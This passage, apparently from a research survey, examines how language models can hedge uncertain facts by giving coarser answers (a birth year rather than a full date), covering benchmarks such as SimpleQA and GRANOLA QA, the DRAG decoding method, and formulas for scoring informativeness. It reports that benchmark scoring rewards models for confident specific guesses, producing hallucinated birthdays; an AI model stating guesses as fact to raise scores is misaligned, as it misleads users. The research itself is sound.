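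On the hard questions, the students avoided 29 wrong answers but also gave up 16 right ones. When they did answer, they were right 39% of the time, hardly more than the 37% for students who had to answer everything, so they were not very good at telling which answers to withhold. Omission, like coarsening, needs good judgment about one's own doubts. Even so, omitting answers was worthwhile here if a false answer does more than about half as much harm as a true one does good, and many people would set the harm higher than that.

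How vague an answer can be and still be acceptable depends on the question and on who is asking. The Israeli judges accepted "1920–1950" for when Franklin Roosevelt was first elected president. They rejected an equally wide range, "1900–1930", for when David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, immigrated to the country, but accepted "1900–1910". Every Israeli high-school student learns about Ben-Gurion, so a vague answer about him would seem odd. Someone who writes for unknown readers, as a language model often does, has to guess how vague an answer those readers will accept.

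An overly coarse claim can confuse readers as well as waste their time. Grice notes that people who get more information than they need may look for a point in it. If a biography says its subject was "born in the twentieth century", a reader might wonder why anyone had thought otherwise, so it would be better to leave the birth out.

### Keeping the best guess

Gregory Lewis defends precise claims, mainly forecasts, in a forum essay, *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020). Suppose someone's best guess is that there is a 12% chance of the United Nations declaring a famine in South Sudan this year. To avoid sounding too sure, she might round this to 10% or say "pretty unlikely". Lewis thinks she should say 12% and add how far she would expect the estimate to move with more work, which he calls its resilience. She might say that another five hours of work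 would probably shift it by six percentage points.

He objects first that vaguer wording is ambiguous. A reader of "roughly 1000" can't tell whether the speaker doubts the last digit, the last three or all of them, and people understand words like "unlikely" very differently. He also objects that rounding loses information that someone may need later. If an analyst multiplies several estimates to judge whether famine prevention is worth funding, rounding one of them from 12% to 10% lowers the result by a sixth.

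Lewis cites forecasting studies as evidence that the extra digits mean something. The studies use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and what happened. Rounding forecasts to seven levels made the scores significantly worse, even for mediocre forecasters. Rounding to the nearest 10% made them significantly worse only for "superforecasters", the people with the best records. Lewis suspects that it also hurts the others, but too little for the studies to detect. He argues that a last digit only slightly better than chance still helps on average, and that rounding it off can't be expected to help.

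That is plausible, though the loss may be tiny. Lewis remarks that rounding a percentage to the nearest ten throws away half its information. This is technically true, because each of the two digits narrows the possibilities by a factor of ten. A reader of the essay objected that the first digit matters much more than the second, and Lewis agreed. He also concedes that precision sometimes isn't worth the words. For example, a person going into town can say she'll be back in about a quarter of an hour without estimating her margin of error.

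The argument applies to facts as well as forecasts. In the invented example of Mark Bils's birthday, the speaker gave 22 March 1958 a probability of 0.10 and the year 0.80. If she says only "in 1958", a listener who shares her 80% confidence in the year but knows nothing else would give each day a probability of about 0.002. Knowing that the speaker thinks 22 March is about 45 times as likely as that would help someone searching a register of births decide where to start.

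A doubtful detail is worth passing on only if the speaker's guesses at that level of detail are better than chance. ChatGPT gave three birthdays for the real Mark Bils, all with the wrong month, so offering any of them with a "probably" would have added nothing true to an answer that gave only the year.

Another reply to Lewis, in his own terms, is that Ellinger and Groh's hedge about Einstein's birth, "probably March 10, 1879", is as ambiguous as "roughly 1000". Einstein was born on March 14, so the month and year are right, but a listener can't tell that they are more likely to be right than the day. Replacing "probably" with a number doesn't solve this. "I'm 10% sure it was 22 March 1958" could come from someone who is 80% sure of the year or from someone barely more than 10% sure of it.

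A writer can fix this by stating the doubt separately at each level, as in "in 1879, probably in March, perhaps on the 10th". But that is still coarsening, with the best guess added back. Lewis's examples for quantities do the same. He suggests "I think Alice is 165 cm tall", with a range of 130 to 190 cm that he is 95% sure of. The range is a coarser claim, so his objection applies to replacing the best guess with a coarser claim, not to giving both.

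Giving both takes more words. That is fine for one important number, but a biography with 30 such qualifications would be hard to read. There is also some disagreement over how to express the doubt. According to the survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), studies have tended to find that speakers prefer to express uncertainty in words while listeners prefer numbers. In medicine and intelligence analysis, where misunderstandings can be dangerous, speakers tend to prefer numbers too.

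### What a listener infers from a coarse answer

Supporters of stating the doubt also worry that a less specific claim hides that the speaker held something back. "Born in 1958", for example, sounds like a complete, confident answer. Whether it misleads listeners depends on how they interpret it.

Grice gives an example in which a listener works out the truth from a vague answer. A traveller who plans to visit a friend asks where the friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is plainly less than the traveller needs. If he assumes that the speaker is trying to help, the most likely explanation is that she couldn't be more specific without saying something she had no evidence for. He concludes that she doesn't know the town. Grice uses the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without saying it.

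A listener will infer from a vague answer that the speaker doesn't know more only if he expected more detail and believes she would have given it if she could. A reader of a short biography may expect no more than a year of birth, so "born in 1958" gives him no reason to suspect that the writer doesn't know the day. Even when a listener notices that an answer is vague, the speaker may know more than she says. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) discusses speakers who know the exact figure but give a vaguer one because the extra detail would be irrelevant, as a runner might when someone asks how fast she can run the steeplechase. A speaker may also be unwilling to say more.

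Experiments show that people read precision as a sign of knowledge. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, gave 90 students an announcement about a construction project and asked for the earliest and latest dates it was likely to finish. Those dates were on average 140 days apart when the announcement gave the project's length as "1 year", 105 days apart when it said "12 months", and 84 days apart when it said "52 weeks". The three phrases describe almost the same length of time, so the students were responding to the choice of unit.

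This can affect what people do. In another of their studies, people chose a GPS device to rent for a 90-minute hike. When the cheaper device's battery was described as lasting "up to 120 minutes", 57% chose it. Only 26% trusted "up to 2 hours" enough to choose it. The larger number may also have made the battery seem to last longer, so this result is less clear than the one about the construction project.

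People also trust precise figures more. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer found that people judged someone who answered "2,611 miles" to be more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles". As InvestmentNews reports in *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, they then had 163 people play a price-guessing game with suggestions from an audience. The players preferred to take further advice from those who had suggested figures like $63 rather than figures like $60.

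This trust has some basis among people. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) found that estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that the number of figures gave information about the speaker's confidence that her own rating of it did not. But this link doesn't hold for a language model that gives a full date of birth whether or not it knows one. If three samples give three different birthdays for Bils, all three answers look equally well informed. That is a good reason not to state the full date plainly, though all three alternatives avoid that.

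Listeners stop drawing conclusions from precision when they have reason to doubt the speaker. Zhang and Schwarz told 128 people that a new car would come out in "2 years" or "104 weeks", and asked how long any delay was likely to be. When the news came from the company's chief research officer, the average answers were 17.6 months for "2 years" and 9.6 months for "104 weeks". When it came from a rumour on a fan website, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. In a similar study about a power cut, "96 hours" and "4 days" led to different expectations only if the power company had a reputation for honesty.

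It may also matter whether the speaker is human. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, told 112 people the retail price of a DVD drive and asked what the shop had paid for it. When the retailer gave the price, people guessed that the shop had paid $8.20 less than a price of $30, but only $4.70 less than a price of $29.75. When a computer program reported the price as an average across several shops, its roundness made no significant difference, apparently because people didn't think the program had chosen how precise to be.

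That program only fetched prices and calculated an average, whereas a chatbot holds a conversation, so its users may well treat it more like a person. But if they treat it like the program, they won't take "in 1958" as a sign that it doesn't know the day.

In the same paper, precision affected participants' estimates only when the detail was relevant. Participants heard that the basketball player LeBron James, who ranked fifth in the league for shooting accuracy, made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. The more precise figure raised their estimates for the player ranked eighth from 41.0% to 47.3%, but had no reliable effect on those for the player ranked 108th.

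So a coarse answer reveals ignorance best when someone has asked directly for the detail, as the traveller did. If someone asks "When exactly was Bils born?", the answer "in 1958" makes it fairly clear that the speaker doesn't know the day, and "I don't know" is clearer still. Readers of a long text who never asked for the birthday probably won't notice that the date has been made less specific or left out. A writer who wants them to notice has to state the doubt, but she can do so without offering a guess she doesn't trust, as in "Born in 1958 (exact date uncertain)."

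## Do models know the coarse fact when they get the detail wrong?

Making a doubtful claim coarser only helps if the speaker knows the coarser fact. The three birthdays ChatGPT gave for Mark Bils all had the right year, so "1958" would have been a good answer. Other wrong answers are also wrong at the coarser level. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai was born in autumn, so giving only the month or season from any of these dates would still have been false.

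There is some reason to expect the Bils pattern to be common. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that models inevitably make mistakes about facts that lack repeated support in their training text. Any text that gives someone's full date of birth also gives the year, and other texts give only the year, so the year probably appears in the training text more often than the day. This doesn't show how often models know the year but get the day wrong, and most tests can't measure that.

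### How ordinary tests reward too much detail

Most question-answering tests compare a model's answer with reference answers at a single level of detail. In an example from Yona and colleagues, the question is "Where is the headquarter of Guildhall School of Music and Drama?" and the reference answer is the Barbican Centre. "London" is marked wrong, although it is true. If "London" is added to the accepted answers, it gets the same score as "Barbican Centre", although it is less specific.

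Software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, not wording, doesn't solve this. When Yona and colleagues tried one such program, BLEURT, answers that matched the most specific reference scored 0.83 on average. True but coarser answers scored 0.28, barely more than the 0.26 for false ones.

Each question in SimpleQA, a widely used test from OpenAI, specifies how detailed the answer must be. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the 4,326 questions have to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". About a third of the answers are dates. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the question asks for a full date, a true answer of "1958" neither contains the reference answer nor contradicts it, so it counts as not attempted, just like "I don't know". That is reasonable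 if the asker needs the exact date, but the score doesn't show whether a model knew the year or nothing at all.

This way of grading is still in use. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, keeps the three grades. *Cortex* (2026) tells its grader to treat answers "too vague to make a factual claim" as not attempted, but also to mark incomplete answers as incorrect, so an answer that gives only the year might get either grade. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran four model-based graders twice on the same answers. Verdicts such as "coarser" and "partial" were among the most likely to change between runs.

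Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than a blank. They note that these guesses tend to be specific, like "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". Nine of the ten popular model tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

The usual remedy is to deduct points for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p exceeds t.

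This discourages wild guesses, but it doesn't encourage the model to give the year. The speaker from earlier sections assigns a probability of 0.10 to Bils's full date and 0.80 to the year. If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point.

| How the test awards points | Full date | Year | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the full date earns a point, errors cost nothing | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the full date earns a point, errors cost one | −0.80 | −0.20 | 0 |
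| Any true level earns a point, errors cost nothing | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the second row, a true year scores zero because it counts as not attempted, while a false year loses a point because it contradicts the reference. The speaker therefore does best by saying nothing, even though she is 80% sure of the year. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more suitable aim, in which the model gives the most useful response it is at least t confident in. For this speaker that would be the year, but a test can reward it only if the grader accepts years.

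The arithmetic shows what such tests reward. It is less certain that the tests cause models to give too much detail, because that depends on developers choosing models by their scores. Kalai and colleagues show how this could happen. They had four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also got fewer questions right, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. Yona and colleagues suggest another possible cause, compatible with the first: a model may favour a format that is common in its training text, such as a full date, over a less detailed answer that is more likely to be true.

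### A test that accepts several levels

To find out what models know at coarser levels, Yona and colleagues created GRANOLA QA, short for "granularity of labels". They began with EntityQuestions, an existing collection of questions made from templates such as "Where was [X] born?" and "Who is the author of [X]?". They then added coarser answers in three steps:

1. They looked up the names in each question and answer in Wikidata, a free database of facts, and took its short descriptions. Michael Madhusudan Dutta, for example, is a "Bengali poet and dramatist".
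2. They gave the question, the answer and the descriptions to PaLM 2-L, a Google model, and asked it to list correct answers from the most to the least specific, stopping before they became trivial.
3. They removed trivial answers, such as "person", and questions whose descriptions didn't fit. The question about who wrote *Enduring Love*, for instance, had come with a description of the film.

This produced 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 accepted answers each. For example, the accepted answers to where Fiona Lewis was born are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". For the author of *The Adding Machine*, they are "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". Yona and colleagues checked 124 questions by hand and found no false answers, but 6% of the cases were trivial and 9% were in the wrong order. The questions cover 16 relations, such as birthplace, owner and spouse.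 None asks for a date, so the test doesn't cover the Bils example that motivated it.

An answer counts as accurate if it matches any of the accepted answers, however coarse, so "England" counts as much as "Westcliff-on-Sea". A separate informativeness score gives coarser answers less weight. To check for a match, a program computes F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the accepted answer and the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the model's. "London" scores 0.4 against "London Borough of Sutton", because the two shares are 1 and 1/4. The answer matches if its best score is above a set threshold.

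### Finding what several answers have in common

Yona and colleagues also proposed a way to get coarser answers out of a model without retraining it, called Decoding with Response Aggregation, or DRAG:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A model receives all the answers and replaces them with the most specific answer that is consistent with every one of them.
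3. If the answers have nothing meaningful in common, it says "I don't know".

In an example from the instructions, the answers to a question about a birthplace are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, and the combined answer should be "Germany". Majority voting, a common method, would have given "Hamburg". Because the combined answer has to fit every sample, taking more samples or making them more random tends to make it coarser. One stray answer can have a large effect. If "Berlin" had been "Vienna", "Germany" would no longer have worked.

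The DRAG experiments used two sizes of PaLM 2, a 2023 model. Under standard decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next word, accepting coarser answers raised measured accuracy by only about 5 points. PaLM 2-L matched the most specific answer on 49.5% of questions and only a coarser one on another 5.6%. It usually gave specific answers even when they were wrong. With DRAG, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. Asking the model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty also made this gain much larger than under standard decoding.

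The 20 points are the difference between two ways of grading the same DRAG answers, not between DRAG and standard decoding. The figures for the smaller model, PaLM 2-M, show this more clearly. The first column is an approximation calculated from the others, assuming the model almost never said "I don't know" under standard decoding.

| PaLM 2-M | Right in full detail | Right but coarser | Wrong | "I don't know" |
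|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decoding | 45% | 5% | 50% | – |
| Allowed to say "I don't know" | 39% | 5% | about 36% | 20% |
| DRAG | 37% | 20% | about 36% | 7% |

With DRAG, the model gave an answer that was true at some level of detail to about 57% of the questions, compared with 50% under standard decoding. But it gave fewer answers that were right in full detail, so DRAG must have dropped some correct details or made them less specific.

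Coarsening looks better when compared with answering "I don't know". Both methods cut errors by about the same amount, but when the model could only answer or abstain, it gave a true answer to about 44% of questions, 13 percentage points fewer than with DRAG. Many of its abstentions seem to have been unnecessary, because it could have said something true.

Yona and colleagues also sorted the questions by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets. When only the most specific answer counted, accuracy fell steeply for obscure subjects. When a correct answer at any level of detail counted, DRAG's accuracy levelled off but standard decoding's did not. They conclude that models know something about very obscure people and things, but in less detail. But they measured accuracy only on the questions the model answered, so responding "I don't know" about the hardest subjects would have kept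 a model's accuracy up.

### Cutting dates back to the year

Ellinger and Groh provide more direct evidence, from newer models. They tested the models on when and where about 160 prominent people were born and died, choosing the people from a Wikipedia list of essential biographies. A program then shortened any date more specific than a year to the year alone and left coarser answers unchanged. Because the model wasn't asked again, any correct year was already in its original answer. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, is the share of failed answers that became correct.

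| Model | Original dates right | Right when cut to the year | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% | 75% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 84% | 59% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 83% | 67% |

When these models got a date wrong, they had the right year more than half the time. Gemma, for example, said the film director David Lean died on 20 April 1991, but he died on 16 April that year.

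Some of the improvement comes from incomplete reference dates. If Wikidata records only a year, a full date counts as wrong because the month and day can't be checked, but the same answer shortened to the year counts as right. The people are famous, so the results may be worse for someone less famous, like Bils.

Reducing dates to the year gave these three models the best balance of accuracy and information on the test questions themselves. Ellinger and Groh's smallest model, LFM2.5-1.2B, did best when they reduced its dates to the century, which raised its accuracy from 14% to 87%. Reducing places to the country raised accuracy from 44% to 64% for Ministral and from 40% to 61% for Qwen.

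DRAG did less well on the same dates. It raised Qwen's accuracy to 71% and Gemma's to 63%, but lowered Ministral's to 23% and LFM's to 9%. LFM sometimes repeated parts of its instructions instead of combining the answers. So for DRAG to work, a model has to know the coarse fact and also be able to work out what its answers have in common.

DRAG also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. All 20 of Gemma's sampled answers put the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898, but he was born in 1893. For Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president, all 20 answers gave Nairobi as the place of death, but he died in Mombasa. "Kenya" would have been true, but DRAG has no basis for replacing "Nairobi" with it when every answer agrees.

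### Knowledge or a good guess?

A model can give a true coarse answer about a person without knowing anything about them. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that someone could guess from a Russian-sounding name that a person was born in Russia, but would be much less likely to guess the city. One of Ellinger and Groh's examples of successful coarsening has the same weakness. Qwen originally said that Xi Jinping was born in Fuping, in Shaanxi Province, and after training it said "the People's Republic of China". The new answer is true, since he was born in Beijing, but it requires very little knowledge.

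Models seem to use such clues. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) lists bias from people's names among the shallow cues that can lead a model to a correct answer. Even a detailed answer can be a guess. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a model that infers Italy from the name "Enrico Fermi" and then guesses Rome, where the physicist was born. It says a good model should make educated guesses like this when a fact is missing from its training data.

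Even a correct guess based on a person's name tells the asker little that he couldn't have worked out himself, because he can see the name too. Such guesses are also most likely to be wrong when he most needs help, as with someone who has a Russian name but was born in Argentina. Yona and colleagues' test for trivial answers doesn't catch these guesses, because blanking out the name also removes the clue that makes "Russia" easy to guess.

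Guessing, as well as partial knowledge, could explain why DRAG's accuracy levelled off for obscure subjects. An obscure person's surname suggests a country just as well as a famous person's does, so guesses about countries should stay about as accurate even when the model has read almost nothing about the person.

The evidence from dates is much harder to explain this way. A name may suggest a century, which makes LFM's 87% less impressive, but it can't reveal a year. Ministral had the right year 75% of the time, while someone who always knew the right decade and picked a year from it at random would be right only 10% of the time.

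Researchers could separate knowledge from guessing for places and professions by asking the same questions about invented people. No training text mentions these people, so the model can only guess. Researchers would pair each real person with an invented one whose name suggests the same country and period, and require the model to answer about both. They would then grade the answer about the invented person against the facts about the real one. The share of these answers that match, g, would estimate how often guessing succeeds.

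Suppose the model knows the answer for a share k of the real people and guesses for the rest. Its accuracy on real people, a, is then

a = k + (1 − k) × g, which gives k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

If a hypothetical model named the right country for 80% of the real people and 65% of the invented ones, it would know the country for about 43% of the real people. Most of its apparent knowledge would disappear if g, the rate of correct guesses, were close to 80%. For Ministral's years, even a g of 10% would leave k, the share it knows, at about 72%. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats knowledge as all or nothing and assumes that the model guesses equally well about invented people and real people it doesn't know.

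Researchers could also test DRAG on the invented people, this time allowing "I don't know" as an answer. That would always be the right answer, so if DRAG answered "Russia" instead, the samples would have agreed because of the name. Another test could use real people whose names suggest the wrong country. A model that knew where they were born would do about as well on them as on equally famous people with typical names, while one that relied on names would do much worse.

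Neither Yona and colleagues nor Ellinger and Groh report a test of this kind. When preparing some of their training data, Ellinger and Groh check whether a model rates the true answer above 20 false ones of the same type. But the false answers come from other questions, so clues in the question being asked may not fit them. For example, if a novel has a Russian title, a model could rate "a Russian novelist" above "a Scottish novelist" without knowing who wrote it. It would need to know more to choose between "a Russian novelist" and "a Ukrainian novelist".

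## How much a coarser claim still tells the reader

A method can get nearly all its claims right by making them vague enough, so its error rate means little without a measure of how much information remains. "In 1958" obviously tells the reader more than "in the 1950s", but researchers have to quantify how much more to compare coarsening with deletion over a whole biography. They have proposed several formulas, which give very different numbers for the same claim.

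### Counting steps down the ladder

The simplest approach uses only a claim's position on the ladder. In GRANOLA QA, Yona and colleagues number the accepted answers from the most specific down, and an answer that matches number i scores

exp(−λ(i − 1))

Wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero. The constant λ sets how fast the score falls as answers get coarser. If λ is 0.5, the first three answers on a ladder score 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

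Each step to a less specific claim multiplies the score by the same factor, however much detail it loses. One ladder goes from "Westcliff-on-Sea" to "Essex", and another from "Friedrich Hayek" to "an economist". "Essex" and "an economist" get the same score, although the first narrows a birthplace to one English county and the second gives only a man's profession.

The score also depends on how many steps the ladder has. For the place where Marcel Gaumont died, the model that wrote the ladders listed Paris, Île-de-France and France. If it had skipped the region, "France" would score 0.61 instead of 0.37. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl et al., 2026) puts all the ladders on a common scale from 1 (most specific) to 4 (least specific). "England" appeared 487 times, with an average position of 3.25 and a variance of 0.44, so its rank changed considerably between questions. Sometimes the order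 is wrong. For the owner of a stadium in Utah, the ladder ranks "a public university" above "a public university in Utah", so the vaguer answer scores higher.

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) trains models with a gentler reward formula. A correct answer at level j earns 1/√j, which is 0.71 at the second level and 0.58 at the third. Its ladders average 8.9 levels because two thirds of its questions ask for lists, such as the awards Barack Obama has received. Naming one award is the least specific level, naming two is the next, and so on up to the full list. Equal steps make more sense for lists, where each step adds one item, than for places or professions.

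Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, do not use ranks. Their method allows the original claim (worth 1), one coarser version (worth 0.6), or omission (worth 0). In their example, a draft gives the place and year in which an agreement was signed, but the evidence supports only the place, Geneva. The coarser claim "signed in Geneva" gets 0.6, and the even less specific "signed in Europe" would get the same score.

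A fixed weight is easy to apply, and it may do little harm if the coarser versions are all about equally vague. But it gives writers no reason to keep any detail, because "in 1958", "in the 1950s" and "in the twentieth century" are all worth 0.6 if true, and the vaguest is the most likely to be true.

### Counting the people who fit

Other measures score how far a claim narrows the possibilities. The simplest is Bar-Hillel and Carnap's 1 − p, where p is the claim's probability. For someone who knows only the century, it gives "in 1958" a content of 0.99 and "in the 1950s" 0.90, which makes a tenfold difference in precision look small. Most newer measures use logarithms, which in effect count how many times a claim cuts the possibilities in half. Finding one person among 1,024 takes ten halvings, or ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

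Goren and colleagues define the information in a claim about a person as

1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) / log(number of all people)

The score for a claim about a person depends on how many people the claim fits, and ranges from 0 if it fits everybody to 1 if it fits only one person. The counts come from Wikidata, which listed 12,352,844 people at the time. Of these, 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" scores about 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores about 0.28. It therefore keeps about 70% of the information in "born in London", although it fits nearly seven times as many people. Scores for claims about cities or books use counts of cities or books instead.

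Unlike a rank, this number doesn't depend on the other versions of the claim, so it can be used to compare claims from different ladders. To measure coverage, Goren and colleagues remove duplicate claims from each answer, add up the scores of the rest, and divide the edited answer's total by the original's. Adding the scores can still count the same information twice. Someone who has read that a woman was born in London learns little from also reading that she is English, but both claims count in full.

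The counts are another source of error. A language model turns each claim into two questions, such as "How many people are there?" and "How many people were born in London?", and a program translates these into Wikidata queries. Wikidata mostly covers notable people, and its records have gaps. To see how much these limits matter, Goren and colleagues had an AI agent estimate the counts for 500 claims by searching the web, and a person did the same for 100 of them.

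| | Agent's estimates (500 claims) | Person's estimates (100 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata score within 0.05 | 51% | 50% |
| Average size of the error | 0.135 | 0.113 |
| Average error, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative | +0.027 | +0.005 |
| Correlation with Wikidata score | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The average error of 0.113 is about as large as the difference between the scores for "born in London" and "born in England", so the score for any single claim is rough. Overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel out, so the totals over many claims used to calculate coverage should be more reliable. The test checks only whether the counts are right, not whether readers would find a claim with a score of 0.4 twice as informative as one with 0.2.

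Some claims are hard to count, such as "he was known for his work with actors". *Core* (2024) estimates probabilities instead. It gives a claim the weight −log P, where P is how likely the claim is given only generic statements about the subject, so an expected claim gets almost no weight and a surprising one gets a lot. P comes from a model trained to estimate how probable one sentence makes another. Counting how often words appear together in text would not work well, because people seldom write down what is obvious. But every weight then depends on the model's estimate, which is harder to check than a count.

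### Scoring a birth date

Dates need neither a database nor a model, because the calendar fixes how many days each answer covers. Ellinger and Groh score a correct date as

G = log(W / w) / log(W / d)

Here W is the range of dates considered possible beforehand, w is the range the answer covers, and d is the shortest range that counts, one day. They set W to 1,000 years, or 365,000 days. An answer giving the year narrows this range 1,000-fold, and one giving the day narrows it 365,000-fold, so the score for a year is log 1,000 / log 365,000, or 0.54. The table compares this with the other scores for the same ladder, with λ set to 0.5 in Yona and colleagues' formula.

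| Correct answer | Yona and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Ellinger and Groh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 1958 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| December 1958 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 1958 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| the 1950s | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| the twentieth century | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

On Ellinger and Groh's scale, going from the century to the decade adds 0.18, and so does going from the decade to the year, because both steps narrow the range tenfold. Going from the year to the day adds 0.46, so almost half of the information in a full birth date is in the day and month. Giving only the year leaves out that information if the speaker knows it, but keeps her from getting it wrong if she doesn't.

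The formula also works for ranges that aren't among the standard levels. "1958 or 1961" covers two years and would score 0.49, well above the score for the decade. If "around New Year 1960" means a particular week, it would score 0.85. The narrowest standard level that covers both sides of that New Year is the century, which scores 0.18. However, Ellinger and Groh use a fixed list of levels and don't evaluate answers of the form "either A or B".

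The scores also depend on the choice of W. A reader who already knows that Bils was born in the twentieth century has 100 years to narrow down instead of 1,000. For that reader, the century scores 0, the decade 0.22 and the year 0.44. A thousand years is a reasonable range for a list of famous people from all periods, but far too wide for a professor working today.

Ellinger and Groh score places the same way, counting cities instead of days. They start with the 1,092 cities where the people in their data were born or died. A typical continent contains about 307 of these, a typical country 32 and a typical region 4, which gives scores of 0.18, 0.51 and 0.80. Because they use one average for each level, "Luxembourg" scores the same as "the United States", although it leaves far fewer possible cities.

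### How sure a speaker must be to give the full date

A speaker can't decide what to say from these numbers alone, because she also has to consider the chance of being wrong. Ellinger and Groh give a correct answer its score G, no answer 0 and any wrong answer −1. They penalize a wrong answer because, unlike silence, it can mislead someone.

Suppose a speaker is 95% sure of the year. On average, giving it earns

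0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.46

If she gives the full date with confidence p, her expected score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is more than the 0.46 she would expect from giving the year only if p is above about 73%. Without a penalty for wrong answers, her expected score is 0.95 × 0.54 ≈ 0.51 for the year and p for the full date, so she should give the full date once she is more than about 51% sure of it.

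In general, if a wrong answer costs k points and she gives the year a probability of q, the full date is the better choice when

p > q × (0.54 + k) / (1 + k)

With q at 95%, the bar is 88% for a penalty of five points and 91% for a penalty of ten. The bar approaches q as the penalty grows, so a speaker who is very afraid of mistakes should give the day only if she is almost as sure of it as of the year.

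Huang and colleagues also subtract one point for each unsupported claim. With their weight of 0.6 for the year, stating the full date requires 76% confidence, close to Ellinger and Groh's 73%. The two results are close in this example only because 0.6 happens to be near 0.54, the weight for a year calculated from the calendar. The same 0.6 would be much too high for the decade.

The penalty changes the best answer for the speaker with the invented probabilities for Bils's birthday:

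| Claim | Probability | Information (G) | Expected score without penalty | Expected score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on 22 March 1958 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| in March 1958 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.10 | −0.76 |
| in 1958 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| in the 1950s | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| in the twentieth century | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

She should give the year if there is no penalty for errors and the decade if there is one. The penalty can also change which method seems better. When Ellinger and Groh trained Qwen to adjust its level of detail, its score for dates rose with a one-point penalty for each error and fell slightly with no penalty.

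With a penalty for false claims, a speaker also needs more confidence to justify making a coarse claim instead of saying "I don't know". She needs to be more than 50% sure of a full date, 65% of a year, 74% of a decade and 85% of a century. A coarser claim tells the asker less if it is true, so there is less benefit to outweigh the damage if it is false.

A flat penalty is the same however wrong an answer is. A model that gives Einstein's birth date as 10 March 1879 loses a point, because he was born on the 14th. It would lose the same point for answering 1779. Yaniv and Foster's formula distinguishes between the two answers because it includes the size of the error.

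### Scoring text without a reference answer

All these measures need a ladder, a count or a calendar. A sentence from an ordinary conversation usually comes with none of them. Granuscore, which Ellinger and colleagues developed, estimates from the wording alone how general a text is. It has four steps:

1. A program picks out the phrases that refer to things, such as "a skateboarder" or "the United States".
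2. A language model turns each phrase into a point in a mathematical space. Its developers trained it on WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, so that general terms lie near the centre and specific ones farther out.
3. A second model estimates how general the phrase is from its distance to the centre and its position relative to 999 fixed reference points. This model learned from the GRANOLA ladders.
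4. The program converts the estimate into a percentile among about 119,000 WordNet nouns and averages the phrases in each sentence. For a longer text, it averages the sentence scores but leaves out the highest fifth.

Higher scores mean more general wording. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" scores 55, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82. These numbers are positions in a ranking, so a score of 40 doesn't mean a claim has lost 40% of its content.

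Ellinger and colleagues first tested whether the score puts pairs of GRANOLA answers in the right order. It did so for 89% of pairs from the same ladder and 84% of pairs from anywhere in the data, such as "skateboarder" and "California". Ratings of the same answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini gave the right order for 82% and 77% of pairs, respectively, and counting words did no better than chance.

The result within ladders is good evidence that the score can distinguish a specific answer from a coarser version of it. The result across ladders is weaker, because the "right" order comes from positions on the ladders. The position of "England" varies from question to question, and Granuscore's second model was trained on other ladders of the same kind.

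Two further tests used ordinary text. In 1,000 scientific papers, the introduction scored as more general than the review of related work 69% of the time, as expected, since the review names particular methods and studies. Granuscore also helped predict people's ratings of how specific sentences were. For tweets, sentence length alone explained 24% of the variation in the ratings, and adding Granuscore raised this to 36%. For Yelp reviews, adding it raised the figure only from 52% to 56%.

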